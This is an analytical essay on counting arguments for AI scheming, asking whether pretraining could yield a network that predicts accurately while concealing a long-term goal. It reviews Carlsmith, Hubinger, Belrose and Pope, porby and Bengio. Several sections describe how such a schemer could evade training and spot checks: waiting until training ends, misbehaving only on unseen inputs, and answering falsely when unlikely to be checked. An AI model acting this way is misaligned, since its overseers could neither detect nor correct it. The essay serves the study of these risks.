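Belrose and Pope also compare goal realism with the philosopher Jerry Fodor's attack on natural selection. Where a frog lives, little black dots in the air are usually flies, so a frog that aims at black dots catches as many flies as a frog that aims at flies. Natural selection can't favour one over the other, and endless other targets would work equally well. Fodor thought there had to be a fact about which target the frog was really aiming at, and he rejected the theory of natural selection partly because it couldn't supply one.

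According to Belrose and Pope, the philosopher Alex Rosenberg replied that no fact settles whether a frog is aiming at flies or dots, because nothing in the physical world has content that precise. Evolution only had to produce frogs that snapped at the right times. Belrose and Pope think SGD likewise has the fairly easy task of producing systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

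Rosenberg's reply rules out inflating the count by treating every description that fits the frog's behaviour as a separate goal, because the number of goals would then depend on our vocabulary. Similarly, "make paperclips" and "make paperclips, except on Mars" are different goals only if something in the network would make it act differently on Mars.

But even if we give up the idea that the frog has a true target, we can still ask whether it would snap at drifting black specks that aren't flies. Critics of the essay pointed out that selection can act only on situations that have come up, in the ancestral environment or in the training data. An instrumental predictor would behave unusually only in situations that training hadn't covered, so good behaviour in familiar situations doesn't rule it out.

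### People who scheme

Humans can scheme even though their goals are not a cleanly separate part of their minds. In the EA Forum discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Matthew Barnett agreed that the strict counting argument is very weak, but pointed out that politicians routinely pretend to hold more popular values to win votes. He thinks AIs could robustly pursue goals in the same ordinary sense, even if strong goal realism is false. Another critic argued that some change to a person's brain would surely make them coherently pursue different goals.

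Carlsmith places humans between clean and messy. People can often do a decent job of an unfamiliar task on the first try, so they have something like an engine that can serve new goals. But they may also take a cookie as they pass a cookie jar, even though they didn't want one a moment earlier.

Human scheming shows that a messy mind can scheme, but counting arguments require possible goals to be interchangeable. Carlsmith describes a case where they aren't, in which two equally intelligent and fit people apply for a job on a factory farm. One is a soft-hearted animal rights advocate who wants to give the wages to animal charities, and the other loves the work. Carlsmith expects the second to do the job better, because the advocate will handle the animals less roughly and be distracted by horror and disgust. The advocate's values affect how well he works, so we can't assume that his abilities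 would stay the same if his values changed. This isn't true of everyone, and Carlsmith mentions spies who work successfully inside governments they despise.

Much of the case for scheming starts by assuming a suitable kind of goal-directedness, as Carlsmith does for his main estimate. One critic of Belrose and Pope thinks there are good arguments for a serious probability of scheming if we assume a fixed goal slot and sketch the rest of the design. The critic also has some sympathy for the view that the first AIs capable of transforming the world won't contain the kind of hidden goals that the usual story requires. Byrnes likewise grants that counting provides negligible evidence if we have other reasons to think this sort of scheming isn't a real possibility.

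Assuming a goal slot is harder to justify for a base model, which has not been trained on long tasks. Even for models that have, Carlsmith thinks scheming may require more goal-directedness than the tasks do. AlphaStar, a network trained to play the computer game StarCraft, adapts its play to win. To be a schemer, it would have to win as part of a long-term plan to gain power, which would take a far more goal-directed system. The gap between the goal-directedness needed for the training task and that needed for scheming is probably larger for a network that only has to output probabilities for the next token.

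### A random internal quantity

A commenter in the debate suggested counting goals using the network's own activity instead of a list of things we can name. The argument concerns networks trained by reinforcement learning. It assumes that the network has a goal slot, that its predictions take account of what is in the slot, and that it must deliberately aim at high performance to do well.

A linear probe is a weighted sum of a network's internal activations, which researchers use to read off a quantity the network has computed. Suppose we choose a probe's weights at random and make its output the network's goal. The network probably computes many predictions about distant outcomes to make its decisions, but it needs to compute only one quantity that closely tracks reward. A random probe is therefore much more likely to depend mainly on long-run outcomes than to match reward almost perfectly.

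For example, suppose the activations carry 1,000 independent quantities of equal strength, one of which is expected reward. On average, a random sum gets a thousandth of its variance from reward, but it would need to get nearly all of its variance from reward to match it closely. If 600 of the quantities are long-run predictions, almost every random sum gets most of its variance from them. If only 300 are, almost every random sum gets most of its variance from other quantities, though long-run predictions still supply most of the variance far more often than reward does.

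This gives a definite measure, unlike a list of paperclips, staples and so on. But it is the right measure only if training fills the slot in a similarly random way. Training might strongly favour quantities closely connected with reward, since pursuing those would lead to good performance even before the network understood that it was in training. The commenter allowed that goals of directly pursuing high performance might carry as much weight as all the long-run goals together.

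### From reward to next-token probabilities

The closest thing to reward for a base model is either its next-token probabilities or their accuracy, and the argument has problems in both cases.

The network has to compute next-token probabilities at every position in the text, so they aren't just one quantity among many. In a standard language model, the last step multiplies the final activations, usually several thousand numbers, by a matrix to give a score for every token in the vocabulary, which may contain more than 100,000 tokens. The model then converts the scores into probabilities. Because there are so many more scores than activations, we can normally recover the activations from the scores. Any weighted sum of the final activations is then also a weighted sum of token scores, so a random probe of these activations can't find a quantity separate from the prediction.

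Earlier layers leave more room for long-range predictions. Carlsmith notes that training gives language models an incentive to do computations that help predict later tokens as well as the next one. Partway through a detective story, a network might be working out who the murderer is. But that prediction is about the rest of the story, and surviving training wouldn't help a network that wanted a particular character to be guilty. An instrumental predictor needs a goal that extends beyond the document. Predictions about a real election or company do concern the world outside the document, but a network could make them without preferring any particular result.

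If we take accuracy as the counterpart of reward, a random probe would almost certainly miss it, as the argument requires. But the network might not represent its own accuracy at all. In the cup of tea example, it has to output 0.75 and 0.25, but it doesn't have to calculate how good those numbers are or choose them to increase some other quantity. An agent with long tasks to complete can decide what to do using a part that rates possible outcomes, so it makes some sense to ask what that part might rate highly. A network that only predicts text has much less use for such a part, and without one, a randomly chosen quantity is just another number the network computes.

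## Which goals survive the demand for low prediction loss

According to the second premise of the pretraining argument, if pretraining produces a network with a goal, almost any long-term goal about the world would lead the network to predict text well. How many goals are compatible with a low loss depends on how much the network must do to achieve it.

A network's excess loss is the amount by which its average loss exceeds the minimum set by the entropy of the text. The excess in any single context, averaged over the tokens that might come next, can't be negative, so large errors must be rare if the overall average is small. If the average excess is 0.0001 nats, contexts with an excess of 0.01 nats or more can make up at most 1% of the training text. In the rest, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that no token's probability is off by more than about 7 percentage points. Networks with loss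 this close to the minimum therefore behave almost identically on nearly all the training text, whatever their goals. They can differ substantially only in rare contexts and on inputs that the text doesn't contain.

The demand for low prediction loss excludes any goal that a network pursues openly on ordinary text. In the cup of tea example, a network with the goal of making a coffee company prosper might promote coffee by giving tea a probability of 0.65 and coffee 0.35. Its average loss would be 0.586 nats instead of 0.562, and SGD would push the probabilities back towards 0.75 and 0.25. An instrumental predictor with the same goal would output the correct probabilities and avoid the extra loss.

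Real models have a loss some way above the floor, and nobody can say exactly how far, because nobody knows the true probabilities of natural text. Their loss is therefore compatible with more departures than these figures allow.

### What an instrumental predictor needs

A network that predicts well while waiting to pursue another goal must meet four conditions. The goal must extend beyond the current prediction, and the network must know it is in training and believe that predicting well now will serve the goal later. It must also predict as well as a network that does nothing else, despite the extra reasoning. A network that meets the first three conditions has a reason to predict accurately, and it loses almost nothing by waiting because its outputs don't affect the text during pretraining.

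Byrnes, who imagined the system with an unfinished goal specification, claims more broadly that every goal is compatible with the problems a network solves in training, because the best way to achieve any goal is to scheme and give the right answers. "Every" is too strong, because a network whose goal is to output the word "aardvark" as often as possible right now has no reason to wait, and neither does one that expects later training to erase its goal regardless of what it does. The claim is more plausible for long-term goals that good behaviour could protect.

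Byrnes's argument also applies only to powerful AI that is already able to scheme. He accepts that randomly initialized networks can't do this, and that OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 couldn't either. He argues that if we assume a network has this ability, SGD has already produced it, so its rarity no longer matters.

That assumption is partly reasonable for a base model. To predict text very well, a network needs a great deal of knowledge about the world and some ability to plan. But it could have both without ever applying them to its own situation, so a forecast of what pretraining produces has to include the chance that it does apply them. In the Bayesian formula, including this chance lowers ℓ(g), the probability that a network with a given goal reaches low loss, only for world-outcome goals. If the chance were one in a million and each goal had the same prior weight, world-outcome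 goals would need to outnumber prediction goals by a million to one to make the odds even.

### Whether pretraining encourages these conditions

Situational awareness is a network's understanding of its place in the world, including that it is in training. Hubinger and colleagues argue that pretraining rewards this understanding only weakly, so a pretrained network might lack it for much longer than a network that acts directly in the world and is trained by reinforcement learning. A network can even predict people who understand their situation without understanding its own. Given a description of its circumstances, it can predict how a person would respond.

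Awareness does have some uses in prediction. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that it could help a network model how developers chose the data, or predict other AI systems by examining its own structure. It could also help the network predict machine learning papers, the actions of AI companies, and any of its own outputs that appear in the training text. In a comment, Jacob Pfau argued that the benefit should grow as developers filter their data more strictly. For example, a network that has learned that its developers removed duplicates could predict that a passage it was already trained on is unlikely to appear again. Hubinger agreed that awareness matters in pretraining, though less than in reinforcement learning. He and his colleagues expect that developing awareness will eventually become the most efficient way for SGD to lower the loss further.

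A base model can learn from its training text that companies train language models with SGD, just as it learns facts about whales. But an instrumental predictor must also recognize that it is one of those models and that its present computation is part of its training. Only some of the uses Hubinger and colleagues list, such as introspection, seem to require this recognition.

Pretraining also does little to encourage long-term goals. The loss is myopic, meaning it scores each prediction separately and never rewards a worse prediction now for a better one later. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that SGD would have to take an additional step to make a network care about the distant future. But they also argue that, because people care about the distant future, a network that predicts people well will need machinery for long-term planning, which SGD might fairly easily repurpose to serve a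 goal of the network's own.

They think such repurposing is especially likely during reinforcement learning. It is harder to see what would cause repurposing in pretraining, where the machinery has to plan on behalf of whoever appears in the text. Giving the machinery one fixed goal wouldn't improve predictions that were already accurate.

A further difficulty is that awareness and long-term goals produce instrumental prediction only in combination, while SGD follows small, local improvements in the loss. If a network doesn't know it is in training, making its goals slightly longer-term won't improve its predictions. If it has only short-term goals, learning a little more about training gives it no reason to wait. Even a fully aware network won't predict better if its goal reaches a few minutes further into the future, because pretraining can last for months and the goal has to outlast it.

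This is a good argument against both properties developing gradually from nothing. It is weaker if awareness develops because it helps with prediction, since then only the long-term goal is missing. That goal might also appear as a by-product of the planning machinery, even if some intermediate steps don't lower the loss.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger says a purely predictive loss should produce a predictor, not an agent, "even in the limit". Whether that limit excludes other goals depends on how severely the loss penalizes rare departures from good prediction.

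### One bad prediction in a billion

Suppose a network predicts perfectly except in one context per billion, where it gives the actual next token about 1/22,000 of the probability that a good predictor would. Its loss on that token is 10 nats higher than the good predictor's. The network might be an instrumental predictor that occasionally mistakes a training document for evidence that training is over, and acts on its goal too soon.

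The network's average loss rises by

10 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.00000001 nats.

Nobody could detect departures this rare in the training loss. If each batch holds 10 million tokens, a departure occurs about once every 100 batches and affects only one of the 10 million tokens in that batch.

Over 10 trillion tokens, however, the network departs 10,000 times, which adds 100,000 nats to its total loss. The probability that a network assigns to an entire text is e^−L, where L is its total loss in nats. Applying Bayes' theorem exactly would therefore multiply the odds of this network, against one that never departs, by e^−100,000, or about 10^−43,429. The ratio of 2^100 in Carlsmith's example is only about 10^30, so it would make practically no difference here.

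The same calculation for other rates of departure gives:

| Contexts in which the network departs | Rise in average loss | Total cost over 10 trillion tokens | Effect on exact Bayesian odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per million | 0.00001 nats | 100,000,000 nats | Multiplied by e^−100,000,000 |
| One per billion | 0.00000001 nats | 100,000 nats | Multiplied by e^−100,000 |
| One per trillion | 0.00000000001 nats | 100 nats | Multiplied by e^−100 |
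| None in the training text | 0 | 0 | No change |

SGD probably penalises rare departures more than a crude test of average loss would, but less than an exact Bayesian calculation would. At one departure per billion contexts, training includes 10,000 departures, and each produces a small push against the behaviour. If the departures all depend on the same few weights, those pushes could add up and remove it. At one per trillion, there are only ten departures in all of training, so SGD gets very few pushes, although the exact calculation still reduces the odds to about 4 in 10^44 of their original value.

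Requiring low loss allows any goal that interferes with prediction rarely enough. An exact posterior all but eliminates such goals, and it would also eliminate instrumental predictors that sometimes misjudge whether they are in training. But neither excludes a network that stops predicting accurately only on inputs that never appear in training, such as reports of events that happened after its developers collected the data. This network has the same total loss on the training text as a perfect predictor, so by Bayes' theorem their relative odds stay the same as in the prior.

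Networks whose only goal is prediction have gaps of this kind too. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a proposal for AI that predicts without acting as an agent, discusses predictions that influence the outcomes they describe. Several different predictions might each come true if the model made them, and a purely predictive system would in effect be free to choose among them. This situation never arises during pretraining on text, so low loss doesn't determine which one the network would choose.

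Developers could check some of a model's predictions after training, but Hubinger and colleagues want to use predictors for questions about situations that never occurred, where there is no true answer to compare with the prediction. They are also wary of relying on spot checks where these are possible, because a deceptive model might recognize the check, or give a false answer on the chance that nobody will check it.

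### Dense feedback and goal agnosticism

In *Implied "utilities" of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow*, the forum author porby argues that a predictive loss leaves much less room for unwanted goals than other kinds of training. Porby contrasts it with traditional reinforcement learning, where an agent may have to take many actions before it gets any reward. Such an agent must learn intermediate actions that serve a later goal, and many different goals could lead to those actions. A predictor instead gets an immediate score for every output. Pretraining therefore imposes trillions of constraints, each of which also gives SGD detailed information about how to improve the model.

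Porby hopes the result will be a goal-agnostic system, which *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?* (2023) describes as one that nobody could describe as having unconditional preferences about the world outside it. Such a system can still imitate someone who has preferences, as a base model does when it continues the record of a chess game. Porby compares a language model to a switch with 10^500 positions, only one of which produces a malicious character.

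The switch argument is also a counting argument, but it counts prompts instead of goals, and it depends on the assumption that prompts are close to random. Porby accepts that people could deliberately find the malicious setting, though the character's goal would then come from the prompt.

Dense feedback is effective against the coffee promoter because it penalizes the model wherever its goal affects its outputs. An instrumental predictor has the same reason to predict accurately on every token, so adding constraints does much less to rule it out. Porby concedes that the loss constrains behaviour less outside the training distribution, and that a misaligned optimizer inside the network could in principle persist by predicting extremely well in training.

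Porby's better argument is that such an optimizer would have difficulty developing. In the most plausible story porby has found, some process inside the network learns under conditions more like sparse reward than like the outer loss. It acquires the wrong goal, predicts well on the outputs the network uses it for, and gradually takes over other outputs. To do this, it has to outperform alternatives that fit the predictive loss more directly, and it has to keep its goal early in training while being capable enough to hide it. Porby considers this path "hard and unnatural", though perhaps not impossible.

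Dense feedback matters because a half-formed schemer, one with a goal that it can't yet conceal, immediately makes worse predictions, and SGD can correct it. But this argument is about the path that training takes, so it has less force under low path dependence, which Hubinger's counting argument assumes.

Porby also answers the worry that more powerful optimization would turn a goal-agnostic network into a coherent agent with goals in the world. An ideal predictor's values concern only its own outputs, which it controls completely, so it has no internal conflict to resolve by becoming more coherent. This shows that a very capable predictor could remain one but, as porby acknowledges, not that training leads to such a predictor. Low loss also can't confirm that a network is goal agnostic, because the definition covers its behaviour in all circumstances, including those absent from training.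 Porby expects such networks to produce mostly badly calibrated nonsense on unfamiliar inputs, with no goal behind it, but notes that there is very little evidence either way.

### A count that favours safe predictors

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use counting to reach the opposite conclusion from Hubinger's. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had given a short version of the idea in a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025), where he argued that predictors that act as agents occupy an exponentially small volume in the space of possible predictors.

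The argument is about a proposed system called Scientist AI, which estimates the probabilities of statements instead of predicting the next token. Its training data distinguish verified facts from records that somebody made a claim, so that it can estimate whether the claim is true and not just what people would write. Its training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that nothing in the process selects a predictor for the effects its predictions would have in use. Ordinary pretraining on a fixed collection of text is largely consequence-invariant too, but it does not separate verified facts from claims. Bengio and colleagues worry that a model trained to imitate people's writing may learn to imitate human drives such as self-preservation.

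They sort possible predictors into bands with similar loss and specify some serious harm. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it would raise the risk of that harm above a chosen threshold, even behind a guardrail that withholds any answer the predictor itself rates as too risky. Let R be the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let C be the most that training can multiply the fraction within a band. Their theorem is that, at every step of training,

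probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

The proof takes only a few lines, so the result depends on the reasons for thinking that C and R are small. C is thought to be small because training contains no signal pointing towards the harm, so any increase in the dangerous fraction would have to come from an accidental correlation with something that does affect training.

For R, this is because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one example, a chatbot can seriously harm its users only if the predictor wrongly approves 100 risky replies to each of 100 people. If 1% of predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only as an illustration, and their theorem doesn't assume independence.

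An instrumental predictor's errors wouldn't be independent, because a single goal could produce all 10,000 of them. If one predictor in a million had such a goal and could pursue it successfully, R would be at least one in a million, however many errors the harm required. Bengio and colleagues reply that the harmful pattern is rare within each band whether or not an inner optimizer produces it. They argue for this but don't prove it, and they describe how it could be false. The loss may have flat directions, along which a predictor can change a great deal while its loss hardly changes. If the harmful errors lie in those directions, dangerous predictors could be common. In the extreme case, the predictor changes only on inputs that never appear in training, and its loss doesn't change at all.

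The Scientist AI design tries to close this gap by requiring that safety-relevant questions make up at least a minimum share of training. Suppose the share is one question in a thousand, and a predictor's loss is 10 nats higher on each of them. Its average loss rises by 0.01 nats, a million times more than in the example of one bad prediction per billion. Pretraining on ordinary text doesn't guarantee a minimum share. The requirement is also hard to meet for the Scientist AI, because the objective has to measure how far each answer is from the correct posterior, even for questions about future harms that nobody has observed.

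Bengio and colleagues suggest testing the claim that dangerous networks are rare by training networks from many random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many within a narrow range of losses would refute the claim. Finding none couldn't confirm it, because the dangerous behaviour might appear only on inputs that weren't tested.

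## Counting functions, and why it predicts that networks never generalize

The fourth premise of the pretraining argument is that a class with more members has more prior probability. This is hard to test on goals, because nobody knows how to count them or which ones a trained network has. It is easier to test on input-output functions, because we can count them exactly and check which ones training produces.

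### Eight ways to finish a table

Consider functions that read three bits and answer yes or no. Three bits have eight settings, so each function is a table with eight rows, and there are 2^8 = 256 such tables. Suppose the true rule is to answer yes when the first bit is 1, and a learner sees five of the rows:

| Input | Answer |
|---|---|
| 000 | No |
| 001 | No |
| 010 | No |
| 100 | Yes |
| 101 | Yes |
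| 011 | Not seen |
| 110 | Not seen |
| 111 | Not seen |

Each of the three unseen rows could be yes or no, so 2^3 = 8 of the 256 functions fit the data, and one of the eight is the true rule. On any unseen row, four of them output yes and four output no, so if all eight have equal weight, yes and no are equally likely. More data doesn't help, because after seven rows two functions remain, and they have different outputs on the eighth.

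A learner that gives every function equal weight can therefore memorize the rows it has seen, but it learns nothing from them about any other row. Philosophers know this result from the problem of induction, which asks why we should treat past observations as evidence about new cases. Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, imagines a world with 1,000 ravens, of which we have seen 100, all black. If each of the other 900 can be black or white and every combination is equally likely, the probability that all the ravens are black is 1 in 2^900, or about 1 in 10^271.

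A learner needs to give functions unequal weights. Suppose we give the first-bit rule a prior probability of 10% and divide the other 90% equally among the remaining 255 functions. The same five rows eliminate all but seven of those, which together hold about 2.5% of the prior weight, so the probability of the rule rises from 10% to 80%. With equal weights, the same eight functions fit, but the probability of the rule rises only from 1 in 256 to 1 in 8.

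### A parody about addition

In their AI Optimists essay, Belrose and Pope turned this into a step-by-step parody of the counting argument about schemers. To generalize, meaning to do well on cases outside its training data, a network has to compute a fairly specific function. An overfitting network fits the training data but fails on new cases, and it can fail in almost any way. So more networks overfit than generalize, and other things equal, we should expect SGD to select one that overfits.

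They took their numbers from an experiment by Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, who trained small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, on four-digit addition. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million pairs of numbers to add, and 19,999 possible sums, from 0 to 19,998. The number of input-output mappings is therefore

19,999^100,000,000 ≈ 1.10 × 10^430,100,828.

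A training set of 992 problems settles 992 of the answers. The number of mappings that get all of those right is

19,999^99,999,008 ≈ 2.75 × 10^430,096,561.

A mapping picked at random from these has a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting each unseen problem right, so on average it solves about 5,000 of the 100 million, or 0.005%. Belrose and Pope report that the proportion of mappings with more than 50% test accuracy was too small for their software to compute. We can still estimate its logarithm, which gives a proportion of roughly 1 in 10^185,000,000.

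Yet real networks do learn to add. To study how performance depends on scale, Caballero and colleagues trained more than a thousand networks at each of a range of dataset sizes from 144 to 1,008 problems. Performance began to improve much more steeply at around 415 problems, about 0.0004% of all the pairs. If every function had equal weight, no number of training problems would improve performance on the rest.

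The parody also falsely predicts that wider networks generalize worse, because they can express more functions and most of the extra ones do badly on new data. According to Belrose and Pope, wider networks usually generalize better and never worse, provided that the initial weights and learning rate are scaled to suit the width.

These numbers do exaggerate how many mappings SGD could have found. The dimensions that Caballero and colleagues list imply a network of about 200,000 weights. At 32 bits each, the weights take up 0.8 megabytes, whereas specifying an arbitrary mapping from pairs to sums takes about 179 megabytes. The network can therefore compute at most about 10^2,000,000 of the 10^430,000,000 mappings. A fairer parody would count only functions that the network can compute. It would probably still work, because specifying 992 answers takes only about 14,000 of the weights' 6.4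 million bits, which leaves ample capacity for wrong answers on all the other pairs.

### Poisoned networks

Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland tested whether networks generalize because they can't easily represent functions that fit the training data and fail elsewhere. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) deliberately trained networks to represent such functions. To the usual loss term, which rewards correct answers on the training set, they added one that rewards wrong answers on a separate "poison" set drawn from the same source. A large enough network can satisfy both terms, and it then also does badly on test examples that appear in neither set.

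Ordinary training reached 98.5% test accuracy on a simple task, separating two classes of points arranged in a spiral. The poisoned networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on test data, where guessing would give 50%. On photographs of house numbers, an ordinary network scored 97.1% on test images and a poisoned one scored 28.2%. Both scored 100% on the training images, and they had the same architecture, training settings and initial weights.

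Huang and colleagues also started poisoned training from points along the path that ordinary SGD had taken, and found a bad network close to every one. SGD therefore passes near bad solutions throughout training, so a lack of bad solutions can't explain why networks generalize.

Having enough parameters does not guarantee that a model will generalize. Huang and colleagues compared a neural network of about 270,000 parameters with a linear model of about 298,000 on a standard set of 50,000 small images. Both fitted the training images perfectly, but the network scored 92% on test images and the linear model only 49%. They then trained another network with 13 different optimization methods, two of which did not use gradients, and every version generalized far better than the linear model. They concluded that the preference for good solutions comes largely from the geometry of the loss, not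 the choice of optimizer. For images of house numbers, they estimated that the region of weight space around a good solution was at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than the region around a bad one. The parody argument that networks never generalize leaves out this difference because it counts functions rather than settings of the weights.

Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, repeated the poisoning on two other image datasets and found that the poisoned solutions almost always had smaller volumes. But they also found that a large volume doesn't guarantee good generalization. They compared networks trained on small datasets with networks trained on large ones, measuring the volumes of both on the small datasets. Both kinds of network fitted the small datasets, but those trained on less data had larger volumes and generalized much worse. SGD didn't find the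 better solutions until more data had shrunk the volumes of the alternatives.

SGD therefore doesn't favour good generalization as such. More data helped in this experiment because the bad solutions made mistakes on it. More text wouldn't have the same effect on an instrumental predictor that already predicts the text as well as possible. A difference in volume might still separate it from an honest predictor, and researchers can sometimes detect such differences without test data. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) used a volume estimate to identify a poisoned image classifier from training images alone, although the classifier's behaviour on those images was indistinguishable from a normal one's.

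### The trouble with indifference

Belrose and Pope trace both the parody and the original argument to the indifference principle, which they think is false. It seems to work for coins and dice only because people choose ones that land fairly. Even then, it fails if we describe the outcomes differently. A die can have any orientation as it falls, and giving every orientation equal weight would predict that the die sometimes comes to rest on a corner. If we describe the outcomes as "it happens" and "it doesn't", the principle gives every event a probability of 50%.

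The best-known example is Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a chord at random. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on what "at random" means:

| What gets equal weight | Probability |
|---|---|
| The positions of the chord's two ends on the circle | 1/3 |
| The distance of the chord from the centre, along a randomly chosen radius | 1/2 |
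| The position of the chord's midpoint within the disc | 1/4 |

All three methods spread probability evenly over something. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave a similar example with a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one foot. In Smithson's version, from *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, the probability that the next cube has sides shorter than half a foot is 1/2 if we spread our belief evenly over side lengths, but 1/4 if we spread it evenly over face areas. Spreading it over volumes gives 1/8.

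Doing without any principle of indifference is hard, though. Schwarz imagines a murder that only the gardener, the butler or the cook could have committed. Without further evidence, confidence that the gardener did it would be unreasonable, and Schwarz asks what rule of rationality it would break if not indifference. Carlsmith raises similar cases against Belrose and Pope. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, most of us would spread our suspicion fairly widely, and Carlsmith asks them to explain why that is reasonable if counting possibilities is not.

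In *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009), Michael Huemer chooses what to count by assigning equal probabilities at the most basic level of explanation. Suppose someone draws a marble that may be red, blue or green, and switches a lamp on only if the marble is red. Equal weight on the lamp's two states gives a probability of 1/2 that it is on, while equal weight on the three colours gives 1/3. Huemer chooses 1/3 because the marble's colour determines whether the lamp is on.

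His rule also makes learning possible. If an unknown process produces either A or B each time, equal weight on every sequence of results means that a long run of A's tells us nothing about the next one. But Huemer thinks the process has some fixed chance of producing A, and that this chance helps explain the sequence. If we spread our belief evenly over the possible chances instead, then after *i* results that are all A, the probability that the next is A is

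(*i* + 1) ÷ (*i* + 2).

After 98 A's in a row, that is 99%. This wouldn't solve the three-bit example, however, because the learner picks up only how common each answer is, not the rule. Two of the five known answers are yes, so the same reasoning gives every unseen row a 3/7 probability of yes, whatever its first bit is.

Smithson doubts that Huemer has solved the problem. Huemer's argument compares the hypothesis that the chance is stable with all the alternatives, but a sceptic can add the hypothesis that the chance has been stable until now and will be zero from now on. Both hypotheses fit the past results equally well, so any reason to favour one has to come from the prior. Distinguishing a predictor from an instrumental predictor poses much the same problem.

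Even if we accept Huemer's rule, it is a poor defence of counting goals. Huemer treats causes as more basic than their effects, parts as more basic than wholes, and physical states as more basic than the mental states that depend on them. In one of his examples, someone creates a conscious brain and puts it in one of 4 million possible physical states, of which 100,000 are painful. He thinks the probability of pain is 100,000 ÷ 4,000,000, or 2.5%, and that it would be a mistake to give pain, pleasure and neutrality a third each. A network's weights correspond to the brain's physical states. They determine its behaviour and any goal it has, so under Huemer's rule we would count settings of the weights, or perhaps something more basic, such as the process that sets them.

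### Are friendly goals rare on any measure?

The May 2026 post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, which compared counting goals to reading areas off a Mercator map, uses Bertrand's paradox against forecasts of disaster. According to those forecasts, a superintelligent AI's goal will come from a vast space of possible goals, and humans could survive only a tiny fraction of them. The post argues that the size of this fraction depends on how we describe the space, and that "random" has no meaning until we know how the goals are sampled.

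A critic in the comments replied that the same problem then applies to choosing how to weight minds. There are many ways to do it, but almost none of them give a large share to minds that value human happiness. The critic imagined an enormous transformer and every possible setting of its parameters. Some settings would presumably produce a superintelligence, but only a tiny fraction of those would be friendly, and we would have to build a lot of specific information into the weighting to change that.

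The reply has some merit, as Bertrand's own example shows. The three methods give different probabilities that a chord is longer than a side of the triangle, but they all give a low probability that it is at least 99.9% as long as the diameter (about 2.8%, 4.5% and 0.2%). An event can be rare under every natural measure even if no measure is the right one. But this agreement doesn't show that the event is rare when chords aren't chosen at random. If a machine made the chords by cutting discs in half, every chord would be a diameter.

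The post's author illustrated this with animals. Of the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would give it legs, since most would produce something like a blob of brain. Yet evolution produces legs easily. The author called the critic's reply a counting argument about counting arguments, open to the same objection. But the author agreed that counts give some evidence, and that this evidence is weaker the less the count reflects how training works. The critic accepted that almost all the work is in finding out how training changes the starting odds. By then they disagreed mainly about how much evidence a count gives before anyone has done that work.

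Both of them were discussing friendliness to humans. The critic's reply is weaker when applied to pretraining because, as Hubinger argued, prediction is a simpler target than human preferences. So we can't assume that prediction goals are rare on every reasonable measure just because friendly goals are.

### Carlsmith's reply

Belrose and Pope also applied the parody to Carlsmith's hazy argument. In this version, there seem to be many ways to overfit and still perform well in training, so overfitting should get substantial weight unless we have a reason to think training avoids it. We now know that training usually does avoid it.

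Carlsmith accepts the comparison but doesn't think the reasoning was bad. He thinks someone who knew all the paradoxes of indifference, but had never seen how networks behave, should have given overfitting a substantial probability. Belrose and Pope themselves point out that before deep learning, researchers commonly assumed that a model with more parameters than data points would overfit. A 2006 textbook illustrated the danger with polynomials, since infinitely many pass through any set of points and almost all make terrible predictions elsewhere.

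A commenter added that early researchers probably ran into overfitting, and that networks avoid it now because people found techniques that work. Nobody has yet found such techniques for scheming. The 13 optimization methods count somewhat against this explanation, because networks trained with such different methods all generalized fairly well, although engineers had also developed the architecture of those networks.

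Carlsmith extends his restaurant example to explain why one failure shouldn't discredit counting. Bob's city now has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and Carlsmith would put a high probability on Bob eating Chinese food. We then learn that Bob also went out last week, when he could choose among 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and he played golf. Based on counting, we would have guessed that he went to the cinema, but Carlsmith doubts that this mistake should much change our guess about dinner.

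How well this works depends on how closely the two choices are related. We can infer almost nothing about Bob's taste in food from golf. But overfitting and scheming are both possible results of the same training procedure, and both depend on what SGD selects when the training data don't determine the result. Networks have also generalized on a very wide range of tasks, which is more like watching Bob ignore the most common option hundreds of times. After that, we should trust a count of his options much less.

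To predict that SGD avoids schemers, the critics need to identify a property that SGD favors and that generalizing networks have but schemers lack. Behaving the same way on training and test data doesn't distinguish them, because a schemer pursues the same goal on both. Simplicity is a candidate, and experiments have measured some bias toward it, but a schemer's goal might be simple too. Carlsmith agrees that good evidence about SGD's biases would matter far more than any count, and compares it to learning that Bob sought out Mexican restaurants in another city.

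### Did anyone mean to count functions?

Several critics called the parody a straw man. One pointed out that Hubinger and others talk about bits and complexity, which makes little sense if every function has equal weight. The critic also doubted that equal weight on all functions from states of the world to real numbers is well defined. Hubinger replied that the argument has to count the ways of implementing an algorithm, not the resulting functions.

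Belrose answered that the counting argument is most naturally read as counting functions, grouped together when they correspond to the same goal, and that counting parameters, programs or circuits gives it less support. She thought she and Pope had attacked its strongest version. Their side also argued that in Hubinger's analogy, having more Pascals than Luthers seems to matter only if each Pascal has roughly the same weight as each Luther.

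Both sides are partly right. Hubinger said he was measuring simplicity in weight space, but he estimated it by listing things a Pascal could care about, which is a count of goals. The list doesn't show how many settings of the weights correspond to each goal.

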